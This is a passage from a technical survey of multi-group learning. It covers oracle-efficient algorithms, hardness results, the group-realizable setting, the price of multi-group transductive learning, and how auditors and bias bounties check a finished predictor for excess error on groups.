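3. Look at the label and compute the payoffs. If the person is in $g$, the payoff of a pair $(g,h)$ is the learner's loss minus the loss of $h$. Otherwise it is zero.

The final predictor picks one of the $n$ rounds at random and applies step 2 with that round's pairs.

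Without noise, the pair player would always propose the current leader, and small changes in the scores could make it switch back and forth at the wrong moments. Random noise makes its choices more stable. *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs* (Buzaglo and Hazan, 2026) proves that Gaussian noise on the past examples is enough if the inputs are independent draws from one distribution. For a class of VC dimension $d$, the expected regret after $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{Td}$, up to logarithmic factors, with one oracle call per round.

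The proof bounds how often nearly leading hypotheses disagree on a new input. They rarely do, because they disagree on only a small share of the past inputs and new inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. For arbitrary sequences and $N$ experts, *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) showed that a learner with an optimization oracle still needs computing time of about $\sqrt{N}$. If each expert pairs one of the 206 trillion intersections of thirty yes-or-no attributes with one of 1,000 hypotheses, that is about 450 million steps, and each additional attribute multiplies the number by about 1.7.

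Buzaglo and Hazan's method scores a single yes-or-no answer, but each pair gives two: whether the person is in the group, and which label the hypothesis predicts. Okoroafor therefore draws one of the four possible combinations of answers at random in each round and scores each pair by whether its answers match. Averaged over the draw, this score is half the pair's payoff plus a term that is the same for all pairs, so low regret for the scores means low regret for the payoffs.

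### Why the vote keeps the learner level

The random vote gives the learner an expected disadvantage of zero against the drawn pairs, whatever the label is. In the three-region example, groups 1 and 2 share region B. If the pair player has drawn (group 1, positive) three times and (group 2, negative) twice, all five pairs apply to a person in region B, so the learner answers "positive" with probability 3/5.

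If the label is positive, the learner's expected loss is 2/5. The three positive pairs have no loss and the two negative pairs have a loss of 1, so the payoffs add up to

$$3\left(\tfrac25 - 0\right) + 2\left(\tfrac25 - 1\right) = 0.$$

If the label is negative, the learner's expected loss is 3/5, and the payoffs again add up to zero. In general, the learner's expected loss is the average loss of the pairs that apply, so the differences cancel.

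The pair player has low regret, so no fixed pair has a much higher total payoff than the pairs it proposed. Write $\rho_t(g,h)$ for the payoff of a pair in round $t$, $\bar\rho_t$ for the average payoff under the distribution from which the player draws its pairs, and $R$ for the player's regret bound. Then

$$\max_{g,h} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \rho_t(g,h) \le \sum_{t=1}^{n} \bar\rho_t + R.$$

The vote makes the sum on the right close to zero, but not exactly zero, because the drawn pairs are only a sample from the player's distribution and the learner's answers are random. The left side is the learner's largest regret to any hypothesis on any group. This regret is therefore at most about $R$, which is of order $\sqrt{n(d_G+d_H)}$.

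Dividing by $n$ gives the final predictor a mass-weighted excess error of order $\sqrt{(d_G+d_H)/n}$. This step needs a regret bound that holds with high probability for all pairs at once. Buzaglo and Hazan's bound holds only on average, so Okoroafor proves the stronger version in the companion paper on multicalibration.

### What the better rate costs

The algorithm makes $n(n+1)$ calls to the joint oracle, where the number of examples $n$ is of order $(d_G + d_H + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. This sample size matches the lower bound for learners with unlimited computing power, so using an oracle requires no extra data beyond logarithmic factors.

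Those factors are large, however. Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses, and the groups are the decision trees with three levels of questions on ten attributes, of which there are at most 2.56 billion. The VC dimension is at most 31 for the groups and 9 for the hypotheses. By Hoeffding's inequality, the decision-list method can reach a mass-weighted excess error of 0.05 with 95 percent confidence using about 18 million examples and at most 40 oracle calls. Okoroafor's theorem has an unspecified constant, but even if it were 1, the bound would require about 230 billion examples. By these formulas, the new method needs fewer examples only if $\varepsilon$ is below about $10^{-7}$.

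Both figures are amounts that suffice, and the new method may need far less in practice. But even with only 10,000 examples, it makes about 100 million oracle calls and stores as many pairs, so the decision list looks more practical at ordinary accuracies.

The guarantee is also mass-weighted and does not adapt to group size, so it is weak for small groups.

### Giving each person one fixed answer

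The final predictor is randomized, so its guarantee describes an average over random answers. Okoroafor makes it deterministic when the inputs have a computable order. The order need not be meaningful. For example, one could sort patient records by the first attribute, break ties by the second, and so on. The procedure then has three steps:

1. Draw fresh labeled examples. For inputs that occur often enough to show which label has the lower average loss, always predict that label.
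2. Draw fresh unlabeled inputs, sort them, and divide the input space at these points. Apart from inputs that many people share, each of the resulting cells contains only a small part of the population.
3. Draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each cell and keep it permanently. Predict "positive" for a person if the randomized predictor would do so with at least this probability.

The chance errors in different cells tend to cancel. If there are 10,000 cells of equal mass, fixing the answers changes a group's mass-weighted error by a random amount with a standard deviation of at most 0.005. Nothing would cancel if a fifth of the population had identical records, because a single random number would determine the label for all of them. The first step deals with this case. If many examples of such an input still don't show which label is better, the two labels have nearly the same average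 loss, so the choice matters little.

The procedure needs order $(d_G + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ additional examples, up to logarithmic factors, but no additional oracle calls. Predictions become slower, because a random answer requires checking the $n$ pairs from one round, while the fixed answer requires the exact probability and therefore all $n^2$ pairs. Two patients with almost identical records can also get different answers if they fall into different cells.

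### Why the joint search can be hard

The main limitation of these methods is that they need a joint oracle. Okoroafor proves that, unless P = NP, such an oracle cannot in general be built from two separate oracles, one for groups and one for hypotheses. The proof encodes Max-Cut, the well-known hard problem of dividing the points of a network into two sides so that as many links as possible run between them.

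Suppose the network has $v$ points. In the construction, choosing a group means choosing a sign $s_i$, either $+1$ or $-1$, for each point, and choosing a hypothesis means choosing a sign $t_i$ for each point. With suitable inputs and weights, the joint search has to maximize

$$(v+1)\sum_{i} s_i t_i \;-\; \sum_{i \text{ linked to } j} s_i t_j,$$

where the second sum counts each link in both directions. The first sum rewards the hypothesis for copying the group's signs. Its factor, $v+1$, is larger than the number of links at any point, so copying always pays. Once the signs match, a link within one side lowers the total by 2 and a link between the sides raises it by 2. With $E$ links, of which at most $C$ can run between the sides, the maximum is

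$$v(v+1) - 2E + 4C.$$

For a triangle, $v$ and $E$ are both 3. At most two links can run between the sides, so the maximum is $12 - 6 + 8 = 14$. An oracle that finds this maximum for every network would solve Max-Cut.

Each class is easy to search by itself. A weighted sum over groups alone splits into one term per point, so the oracle can choose each sign separately, and the same is true for hypotheses. The difficulty comes only from the products $s_i t_j$.

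Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth describe a heuristic that alternates between the two easy searches, finding the best hypothesis for the current group and then the best group for that hypothesis. They prove that it soon reaches a pair that neither search alone can improve by more than $\varepsilon$. But this pair can be far from the best one. In the triangle, suppose the heuristic starts with the group whose signs are all $+1$. The best hypothesis copies these signs, and the best group for that hypothesis is the one already chosen, so the search stops at a total of 6, although 14 is possible. A decision-list algorithm that uses this heuristic could therefore stop while some group still has a large excess error.

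Okoroafor's methods work with an oracle whose weighted sum is at most 1 below the maximum. This does not help with Max-Cut, because each additional link between the sides adds 4 to the sum.

Okoroafor's result is about artificial classes in the worst case, and heuristics may work well on real data. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) studied the related problem of checking whether a classifier treats all groups in a rich family alike. They found that this problem is intractable in the worst case for some natural families, but they built a practical learning algorithm on heuristics for it. Okoroafor's result also leaves open whether another multi-group algorithm could reach the best rate with separate oracles, without solving the joint problem.

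### When each person belongs to few groups

The joint search is unnecessary if every person belongs to at most $k$ groups and the learner can list them. The group masses then add up to at most $k$, so at most $k/\gamma$ groups can have mass $\gamma$ or more. The learner can find these groups from a sample, even if the whole family is infinite. Okoroafor's algorithm for this case has three steps:

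1. Draw a sample of unlabeled inputs, list the groups that contain each one, and keep every group that makes up at least a fraction $\gamma/2$ of the sample.
2. Run ERM once on the training examples of each remaining group.
3. Combine the resulting hypotheses with a sleeping-experts algorithm on fresh examples, and average its predictors over the rounds.

To reach a mass-weighted excess error of $\varepsilon$, the learner can set $\gamma = \varepsilon$, because groups with mass below $\varepsilon$ meet the bound automatically. The algorithm then makes at most $2k/\varepsilon$ calls to an ERM oracle for the hypotheses alone. It needs on the order of $(d_H + \ln(k/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ examples, up to logarithmic factors.

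Intersections of attributes are a good example. With $a$ attributes, a group consists of everyone who has particular values for some subset of the attributes. A person belongs to exactly one group for each subset, so $k = 2^a$, which is 1,024 for $a = 10$, however many values each attribute has. If each of the 10 attributes has ten values, there are about 26 billion groups, but few of them can be large. The groups for any one subset are disjoint, so at most 20 of them can each contain 5 percent of the population or more. Across all subsets, at most 20 × 1,024 = 20,480 groups can be that large.

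With $\varepsilon = \gamma = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a sample of 2,244 inputs is enough for the first step. The learner lists 1,024 groups for each input, about 2.3 million entries in all, and keeps the groups that appear at least 57 times. At most 40,960 groups can remain, and each requires one ERM call.

The table shows how these numbers change with the family, again for attributes with ten values and $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

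| Groups | Number of groups | $k$ | $\ln k$ | Maximum number of ERM calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All intersections of 10 attributes | 26 billion | 1,024 | 6.9 | 40,960 |
| All intersections of 20 attributes | $6.7 \times 10^{20}$ | 1,048,576 | 13.9 | 42 million |
| Intersections of at most two of 20 attributes | 19,201 | 211 | 5.4 | 8,440 |

Each additional attribute doubles $k$ and the maximum number of calls, but adds only 0.7 to $\ln k$. Computation therefore becomes a problem long before data does. A developer with many attributes can limit how many a group can combine, as in the last row.

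Hierarchical groups also satisfy the condition, since each person belongs to only one group per level. Age ranges with arbitrary endpoints do not, because every person belongs to infinitely many of them. Large families of decision trees usually fail it too, since one person can belong to a large fraction of the groups. In these cases the learner still needs a joint oracle.

Small groups also require less data when each example belongs to few groups. To bound the plain excess error on every group with mass at least $\gamma$, this algorithm needs a sample size that grows as $1/\gamma$, up to logarithmic factors, rather than the general algorithm's $1/\gamma^2$.

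## Faster learning when every group has a perfect hypothesis

In the group-realizable setting, every group in $G$ has some hypothesis in $H$ that makes no errors on it:

$$\min_{h \in H} L(h \mid g) = 0 \quad \text{for every } g \in G.$$

When every group has a perfect hypothesis, the multi-group guarantee is an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on every group. This assumption is weaker than ordinary realizability, which requires a single hypothesis to be perfect for all groups.

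For example, suppose patients have a condition exactly when a blood reading lies between 40 and 80, and $H$ contains the rules "positive above $t$" and "positive below $t$" for every number $t$. The rule "positive above 40" is perfect for patients with readings below 70, and "positive below 80" is perfect for those with readings above 50. These groups overlap, and the two rules agree on the overlap because both give the true labels there. But no rule in $H$ is perfect for all patients, so adding the whole population to $G$ would break the assumption.

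The assumption that every group has a perfect hypothesis is strong. It fails if members of a group with identical records can have different labels, as happens whenever the outcome depends partly on chance. A developer can refute it by finding a group where every hypothesis makes a mistake on the training data, but a perfect fit to that data does not confirm it.

### Why the error falls faster

In the agnostic setting, a learner may have to tell an error rate of 20 percent from one of 21 percent, which takes a large sample. Here, a single mistake is enough to reject a hypothesis for a group. A hypothesis with a group error above $\varepsilon$ is right about $m$ random members with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. By the union bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no such hypothesis survives on any group if each group has at least

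$$m = \frac{\ln(|G|\,|H|/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

members in the sample. The error therefore falls as $1/n_g$, where $n_g$ is the number of group members in the sample, instead of $1/\sqrt{n_g}$.

With 1,000 groups, 1,000 hypotheses and 95 percent confidence, an error of 0.05 needs 337 members per group, and an error of 0.01 needs 1,682. In the agnostic setting, by Hoeffding's inequality, ERM on each group needs 14,004 members per group for an excess error of 0.05 and about 350,000 for 0.01.

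A good hypothesis can also be easier to find. Ardeshir and colleagues point out that a learner can find a perfect linear separator in polynomial time if one exists, but finding one with nearly the fewest mistakes may otherwise be intractable.

These calculations cover a separate hypothesis for each group, and the learner still has to combine these hypotheses into one predictor. Two hypotheses can each fit their own group's training data but disagree about people in both groups whose inputs are not in the sample. Prepend handles such disagreements, but its guarantee requires about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples even when every group has a perfect hypothesis.

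### The majority vote and its flawed proof

In the first version of their paper, Tosh and Hsu proposed a simple method. The learner runs ERM on each group's examples. For a new person, it predicts by majority vote among the hypotheses of the groups that contain that person. They stated a bound of order $\ln(|G|\,|H|)/n_g$ on every group's error.

Tosh and Hsu first show, correctly, that the vote makes no training mistakes, because every hypothesis that votes on a training example is right about it. They then count $|G|\,|H|$ predictors that the method could output and apply the union bound. But the learner chooses a hypothesis separately for each group, so there can be as many as $|H|^{|G|}$. With 1,000 groups and 1,000 hypotheses, that is $10^{3000}$ predictors instead of a million.

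They later acknowledged the mistake and removed the method from the revised paper. The corrected count gives a bound of order

$$\frac{|G| \ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{n_g},$$

which grows in proportion to the number of groups. By the union bound, an error of 0.05 then takes about 138,000 members per group, whereas the mistaken count would give 475.

An example shows that the original bound can fail. Suppose everyone has a positive label. Two common types of patient, $B_1$ and $B_2$, each make up a quarter of the population, and 10,000 rare types of equal size make up the other half. $H$ contains a hypothesis that predicts positive for everyone and, for each rare type, one that predicts positive for everyone except that type. $G$ contains the whole population and two groups for each rare type, one that combines it with $B_1$ and one that combines it with $B_2$.

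In a sample of 10,000 people, about 61 percent of the rare types do not appear. For each missing type, ERM on each of its two groups may return the rule that is wrong about that type, because that rule still fits the data perfectly. These two hypotheses then outvote the whole population's hypothesis, which is correct. Each hypothesis is wrong about at most one rare type, but together these errors can make the majority vote wrong on about 30 percent of the population, although the original theorem guarantees an error of at most about 10 percent with 95 percent confidence.

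### Searching for a function that fits every group

Ardeshir and colleagues instead run ERM over a larger class, the group-realizable concepts. A group-realizable concept is a function that agrees, on each group, with some hypothesis in $H$. In the blood-reading example, "positive between 40 and 80" is one. The true labels come from such a function, so at least one member of the class fits the training data perfectly, and the learner can output any member that does.

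The class of group-realizable concepts can be very large. If every input is its own group and $H$ contains only "always positive" and "always negative", then the class contains every function. It therefore has infinite VC dimension whenever there are infinitely many inputs, even though $G$ and $H$ each have VC dimension 1. In ordinary learning, ERM over such a class could return a rule that only memorizes the training set.

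It works here because the guarantee concerns mistakes within one group at a time. Inside a group, a concept behaves like a single hypothesis, so the richness of $G$ and $H$ limits the number of patterns its mistakes can form there, no matter how many functions the whole class contains.

Let $d$ be the largest VC dimension of $H$ within any group, and $d_G$ that of the group family. Ardeshir and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every concept $c$ that fits the $n$ training examples satisfies, for all groups at once,

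$$\Pr[x \in g,\ c(x) \ne y] \le \frac{4}{n}\left(\ln \sum_{i \le d_G} \binom{2n}{i} + \ln \sum_{i \le d} \binom{2n}{i} + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right).$$

For a single group fixed in advance, the first term in the parentheses disappears. The constants are small enough for the bound to be informative. With 100,000 examples and both dimensions equal to 10, the error on a group making up a tenth of the population is, with 95 percent confidence, at most 8.7 percent, or 4.5 percent if the group was fixed in advance. Tosh and Hsu's general bound for the agnostic setting is too loose to exclude any error rate on a group of this size.

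The method depends on the group-realizable assumption. In the three-region example, the two groups share region B, so a function that is constant on each group must be constant everywhere. The class then contains only "always positive" and "always negative", and neither meets both groups' targets.

The other drawback is computation. Ardeshir and colleagues prove that finding a concept that fits the data is NP-hard, even when there are few groups and searching $H$ is easy. They encode one-in-three 3SAT, a logic puzzle in which each clause lists three terms and the task is to make exactly one term true in every clause. Each clause becomes a group, and the hypotheses for that group correspond to the ways of satisfying the clause.

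Suppose exactly one literal in each clause must be true, and take the clauses "$a$ or $b$ or $c$" and "not $a$ or $b$ or $d$". Making only $b$ true satisfies the first clause but not the second, because "not $a$" and "$b$" are then both true. Making only $a$ and $d$ true satisfies both clauses. Each clause is easy to satisfy by itself, but it is hard to choose solutions that agree on the variables the clauses share.

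### Letting the hypotheses disagree

A learner can avoid this search by letting the groups' hypotheses disagree and using fresh data to settle the disagreements. Ardeshir and colleagues suggest the variant of weighted voting that first trains one hypothesis per group.

Weighted voting becomes faster in this setting because part of its regret disappears. The term in MLC-Hedge's regret bound that can grow with the size of the group is proportional to the total loss of the hypothesis with which the learner is competing, and a perfect hypothesis has no loss. With a learning rate of 1/2 and an expert for every pair of a group and a hypothesis, the expected number of mistakes on a group is at most

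$$3.72 \ln(|G|\,|H|) + 1.86\,M^*_g,$$

where $M^*_g$ is the number of mistakes that the group's best hypothesis makes. For a million experts and a perfect hypothesis, that is about 51 mistakes, no matter how many members of the group arrive. The bound also shows that a few wrong labels do limited harm, since each mistake by the best hypothesis adds fewer than two to the total.

The version with one hypothesis per group runs in polynomial time if the learner can list the groups and easily find a hypothesis that fits each one. It does so even on the instances in the NP-hardness proof. For groups of mass at least $\gamma$, it needs on the order of $1/(\gamma\varepsilon)$ examples, times a factor that grows with the VC dimension of $H$ and the logarithm of the number of groups.

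Okoroafor extends this approach to infinite families in which each person belongs to at most $k$ groups that the learner can list. The algorithm trains a hypothesis for each large group, as in the agnostic version, but combines them differently. Every hypothesis starts with a weight of 1, and the learner processes fresh examples one at a time:

1. The hypotheses whose groups contain the person take a weighted majority vote.
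2. The learner halves the weight of each voter that was wrong.
3. If the majority was wrong, the learner also multiplies the weight of each voter that was right by 3/2.

The total weight never rises. When the majority is wrong, the wrong voters hold at least half of the voting weight, so what they lose is at least as much as the others gain. With $N$ hypotheses, no single weight can therefore exceed $N$. If the vote makes $M$ mistakes on a group whose own hypothesis makes $E$, that hypothesis ends with a weight of at least $(3/2)^{M-E}(1/2)^E$. Hence

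$$M \le \frac{\ln N + E \ln 3}{\ln(3/2)} \approx 2.5 \ln N + 2.7E.$$

This corrects the failure of the plain majority vote in the example with rare types. Suppose the whole population's hypothesis is "always positive". It starts with a weight of 1, while the two hypotheses that are wrong about a missing type have a combined weight of 2. After the majority makes two mistakes, the "always positive" hypothesis has a weight of 2.25 and outvotes every such pair from then on.

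The final predictor takes the majority of the votes from all rounds, so it gives each person a fixed answer. Its error is at most twice the average error across rounds, because it is wrong only when at least half of the rounds are wrong. Okoroafor proves that achieving a mass-weighted error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $(d_H + \ln(k/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. For intersections of ten attributes, with $d_H = 10$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, this expression is about 400, compared with 8,000 for the agnostic version.

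For general families of finite VC dimension, Okoroafor lists as an open problem whether an oracle-efficient algorithm can reach the fast rate.

### What a large family of groups costs

A learner that needs low error on only one group can reach a mass-weighted error of order $d/n$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the possible labelings within that group. In *The price of multi-group transductive learning*, Bergam, Deng and Hsu (2026) ask by what factor this error must grow when the learner needs low error on every group in a family.

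An oblivious guarantee covers any one group fixed before the data are drawn, even if the learner is not given the group's identity. This is enough for a developer whose predictor will be used at one clinic, as long as the choice of clinic does not depend on the training data. A simultaneous guarantee also covers a group that an auditor picks afterwards by searching for the worst errors.

| Guarantee | Factor is at least | Factor is at most |
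|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | 1 | order $\ln n$ |
| Simultaneous | order $\ln n$ | order $(\ln n)^2$ |

None of these limits depends on the number of groups or on their VC dimension. The upper limit for the oblivious guarantee comes from Ardeshir and colleagues' bound for a fixed group. It is no worse than the usual bound for ERM on a single group, which also contains a factor of $\ln n$.

The bound need not depend on the number of groups because each additional group also adds the assumption that some hypothesis is perfect on it. In the extreme case where $G$ contains every subset of the inputs, one of the groups is the whole population, so the only group-realizable concepts are the members of $H$.

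To prove the upper limit for the simultaneous guarantee, Bergam and colleagues change how they count mistakes. For each concept and group, they record a 1 for a mistake inside the group and a 0 for a correct prediction anywhere, and leave the value undefined for a mistake outside the group. Suppose these records can produce every pattern of zeros and ones on some set of people. Then a single group contains the whole set, because one of the patterns is all ones, and the concepts can label the set in every possible way. The set therefore has at most $d$ members, no matter how rich $G$ is.

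A known theorem about partly defined functions then shows that the proof must cover at most $e^{d(\ln n)^2}$ patterns, up to a constant in the exponent. For fully defined functions the number is about $e^{d \ln n}$, which is why the new bound has an extra logarithm. Ignoring constants, the new bound improves on Ardeshir and colleagues' simultaneous bound when $d_G$ is larger than about $d \ln n$, which is $11.5d$ with 100,000 examples. Bergam and colleagues used commercial AI tools to find proofs of both limits for the simultaneous guarantee.

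The lower limit comes from inputs that the learner has not seen. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common types of people, a coin toss decides each type's label, and every set of ten types is a group. $H$ contains all functions. After 3,000 examples, about 50 types have not appeared. The learner can only guess their labels and gets roughly 25 wrong. Any ten of those 25 types form a group on which the predictor's error is 100 percent. For a group of ten types fixed in advance, the expected error is only 2.5 percent.

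To prevent this, the learner has to see almost every type, and the last few take a long time to appear. Reducing the number of unseen types from 50 to 20 takes about 900 more examples. In general, with about $d/\varepsilon$ types and groups of $d$ types each, the learner needs order $(d/\varepsilon)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ examples, while order $d/\varepsilon$ is enough for one fixed group. No algorithm can avoid the extra $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ factor, because the sample contains no information about the labels of unseen types.

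### When an adversary chooses the data

The penalty can be much larger when the data are not a random sample. In leave-one-out transductive learning, an adversary chooses $n$ inputs and a permitted way of labeling them. The learner sees all the inputs and all but one randomly chosen label, which it has to predict. The error on a group is the probability that the input with the missing label belongs to the group and the learner predicts its label incorrectly.

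Bergam and colleagues construct an example with $k$ groups in which the penalty is at least $(k-1)/2$. The example has one input for each pair of groups, and that input belongs only to those two groups. The permitted labelings fall into $k$ classes, one for each group. If the true labeling is in class $i$, the visible labels determine the hidden label unless the hidden input is one that group $i$ shares with some other group $j$. In that case, the visible labels fit two permitted labelings, the true one and one in class $j$.

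A learner who cares only about group $i$ can always predict class $i$. This is wrong on at most one input in the group, so the error is at most $1/n$. But for an input that groups $i$ and $j$ share, the safe prediction for one group is the risky one for the other. Every labeling has $k-1$ doubtful inputs, and on each the learner must choose between two labelings. Averaged over all labelings, the learner gets half of the doubtful inputs wrong, so some labeling must have at least $(k-1)/2$ expected mistakes, all in one group. With 21 groups and 210 inputs, the error on each group alone can be 1/210, but a learner who has to keep the error low on all the groups has an error of at least 10/210 on one of them.

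This construction needs $k(k-1)/2$ inputs, so its penalty can reach at most about $\sqrt{n/2}$. Bergam and colleagues also prove that the penalty never exceeds the number of groups or $2\sqrt{n}$, whichever is smaller. With 10,000 inputs, the worst possible penalty is thus between 70 and 200. Disjoint groups have no penalty.

The difference from random samples is smaller than it appears from these figures, because the penalties are measured against different baselines. In the example with 21 groups, each group contains 20 inputs that can have any combination of labels, so the VC dimension within a group is 20 and the standard $d/n$ bound would already allow an error of 20/210. The tenfold penalty is relative to the best error on this particular dataset, while the logarithmic penalties for random samples are relative to $d/n$. For a developer with a random training sample, the logarithmic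 bounds are the relevant ones.

In a paper from March 2026, Bergam and colleagues claimed that a learner can reach an error of $d/n$ on every group fixed in advance, without the logarithm. The proof relies on a lemma that some prediction strategy keeps the expected number of mistakes on every group within a certain limit. The argument for the lemma would apply to any set of labelings, but it fails for the construction above, where the limit is less than 1 and every strategy makes at least $(k-1)/2$ expected mistakes on some group. The claimed bound may still be true, but it has no valid proof, so whether an oblivious guarantee needs the logarithm remains open. The October paper does not use the result, and its acknowledgments include thanks to a reviewer for finding a critical error in an unnamed submission.

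## Checking the guarantee on a finished predictor

An auditor can test a finished predictor for excess error without knowing which procedure produced it. The auditor needs labeled examples from the population, a list of groups, and other hypotheses to compare the predictor with. The audit can show that the predictor fails the guarantee, but passing is usually weaker evidence that the predictor meets it.

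### The steps of an audit

1. Set aside a random test sample. Nobody may use it to train the predictor or to choose its settings.
2. Fix the list of groups and the tolerance $\varepsilon$, and compute the predictor's error rate on the test members of each group.
3. Train a challenger for each group by running ERM over $H$ on members of the group who are not in the test sample. The predictor's own training data will do.
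4. On each group's test members, subtract the challenger's error rate from the predictor's.
5. Give each difference a margin that allows for the number of groups tested, and compare the result with $\varepsilon$.

For a single error rate, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give the margin

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $k$ is the number of groups and $m$ the number of test members in the group. With 400 members and 95 percent confidence, the margin is 0.068 for one group and 0.115 when the auditor tests 1,000 groups. If the predictor makes 60 mistakes on the 400 members, its true error on the group is therefore between 8.2 and 21.8 percent if this was the only group tested, and between 3.5 and 26.5 percent if it was one of 1,000. An auditor who used the narrower margin for all 1,000 groups could expect up to 50 of the intervals to miss the true error.

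The margin for the difference in step 4 is twice as large, because one person can change the difference in either direction. It is 0.136 for one group and 0.230 for 1,000. If the difference minus its margin is above $\varepsilon$, the predictor fails. If the difference plus its margin is at most $\varepsilon$, the predictor passes against this challenger. Otherwise, the sample is too small to decide. Reducing the margin to 0.02 for 1,000 groups takes about 53,000 members of each group.

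The auditor often needs fewer group members, because only the people on whom the two rules disagree affect the difference in error. If the rules disagree on at most 10 percent of the group, Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for the lower variance, reduces the number needed from 53,000 to about 5,700.

The disagreements also give a simple test of whether the challenger is better at all. Suppose the two rules disagree on 40 of the 400 members, and the challenger is right on 30 of these. If both had the same true error, the challenger would have a 1/2 chance of being right on each disagreement, and the probability of it being right on 30 or more would be about 0.001. This is strong evidence if we test only one group. But if we test 1,000 groups, the probability has to be below 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, so the challenger must be right on at least 33 of the 40.

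### What a pass leaves open

The challenger may not be the best hypothesis for the group, since ERM chose it from limited data. With 1,000 groups, 1,000 hypotheses and 3,501 training members per group, its error may be up to 0.1 above the lowest in $H$. A predictor with the same error as the challenger could then have an excess error of 0.1. If the challenger is a neural network, there is usually no such bound, because training may not find the network with the lowest training error.

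For a small finite class, the auditor can avoid this problem by comparing the predictor with every hypothesis on the test sample, so that a pass covers the whole class. With 1,000 hypotheses, the number of comparisons rises from 1,000 to a million, but the margin on 400 members rises only from 0.230 to 0.296.

No test can rule out a better hypothesis outside $H$. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* notes that a predictor can be worse than the best possible rule even when no feasible amount of data and computation would reveal it. Showing that a predictor fails is easier, because the auditor can publish the group and the hypothesis that does better on it, and anyone with new data can repeat the comparison.

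### How an audit can mislead

Some groups are too small to judge. In the experiments for *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) left out groups with less than 0.5 percent of the data. In their smallest dataset, with about 10,000 people, a group at this limit has 50 members. Even if all 50 were in the test sample, the margin for a single error rate would be 0.19. When the margin is wider than $\varepsilon$, the remedy is to collect more members of the group or report the result as undecided.

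Repeated use of one test sample makes worthless changes look useful. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 challengers that are no better than the predictor, each of which disagrees with it on 40 of 400 test members. By chance alone, the best challenger will typically look about 5 percentage points better. If the developer adopts it and reports its error on the same sample, the reported error will be too low. A fresh sample can reveal the problem because the apparent improvement will disappear.

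An audit also doesn't test groups missing from its list. A cluster of mistakes among people who share a trait can be a sign that a group is missing, as with the chest X-rays without drains. But some gaps don't show up in the test sample. Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that the data may lack representative members of a group, or the features that would best predict their outcomes. They take it as evidence that the developer needs better data if a group's error stays high after many people have looked for a better hypothesis.

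Errors in the records of who belongs to a group can hide excess error. Suppose a fifth of the recorded members do not belong to the group. Among true members the predictor's error is 0.10 higher than the challenger's, but among the others it is 0.30 lower. The audit then measures

$$0.8 \times 0.10 - 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.02,$$

and a predictor with a large excess error may pass. To detect this, the auditor can verify membership for a random subset and see whether the difference changes. Members missing from the records do less harm if they are missing at random, since the group then only looks smaller than it is.

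Finally, the population may change after the audit. Tosh and Hsu note that multi-group learning covers only subgroups of the population that supplied the training data. A change in the mix of groups does not by itself invalidate the audit. If patients over 70 go from 10 to 30 percent of all patients but are the same kind of patients as before, the predictor's error on them stays the same. If the hospital starts to admit sicker patients over 70, or a new treatment changes their outcomes, the old audit no longer applies. A sign of this is that the error rate on recent cases falls outside the original margin.

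Such mismatches occur in practice. In *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) examined some of the models at Meta that got worse after a correction meant to improve their calibration. Most of these got worse because engineers had specified the training and test data incorrectly. In some cases, the two sets clearly came from different populations.

### Why finding a failing group is hard

An auditor can check a list of groups one by one, but not the trillions of groups in a rich family. Searching such a family without listing every group is as hard as a well-known learning problem.

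To see why, take a predictor that answers "negative" for everyone and a challenger that answers "positive" for everyone. On a group $g$, the mass-weighted gap between their errors is

$$\Pr[x \in g,\, y = 1] - \Pr[x \in g,\, y = 0].$$

The group itself can be used as a classifier that answers "positive" for members and "negative" for everyone else. Its error rate is $\Pr[y=1]$ minus this gap. The group with the largest gap is therefore the most accurate classifier in the family, and an auditor who could always find it could solve agnostic learning for that family. Finding it is hard even though both the predictor and the challenger are trivial.

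Kearns and colleagues proved the corresponding result for parity criteria in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Suppose a classifier gives a positive prediction to half of all people, but to 75 percent of a group that makes up a fifth of the population. Guessing "positive" for members of the group and "negative" for everyone else matches the classifier's decision for 60 percent of people. In general, finding a group with an unusual rate of positive predictions amounts to predicting the classifier's decisions better than chance. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can do this on every population when the groups are defined by intersections of yes-or-no attributes or by linear rules.

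The result concerns the worst case. An ordinary learning method that can learn the groups on a particular dataset can also audit a predictor on it. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression as the search method on data about 1,994 US communities, with groups defined by linear rules over 18 attributes such as racial composition. They found that standard training can produce large disparities on such groups, and they trained classifiers with approximately equal false positive rates across them. However, a heuristic search may miss a failing group.

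### Bias bounties

A developer can also invite outsiders to search for groups on which the predictor could do better. In the bias bounties of Globus-Harris and colleagues, a participant submits a group $g$ and a hypothesis $h$ that is supposed to have lower error on $g$ than the predictor does. The hypothesis is necessary because high error on a group may be unavoidable, for instance if its images are blurry. Participants can submit any group and hypothesis, found by any method.

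The organizer uses a holdout sample to estimate each claim's mass-weighted gap, which is the group's share of the sample times how much lower $h$'s error on the group is than the current predictor's. If the estimate is at least $3\varepsilon/4$, the organizer accepts the claim and puts the group and $h$ as a pair at the front of a decision list, as Prepend does. When all estimates are within $\varepsilon/4$ of their true values, the true gap is at least $\varepsilon/2$ for every accepted claim and at most $\varepsilon$ for every rejected one.

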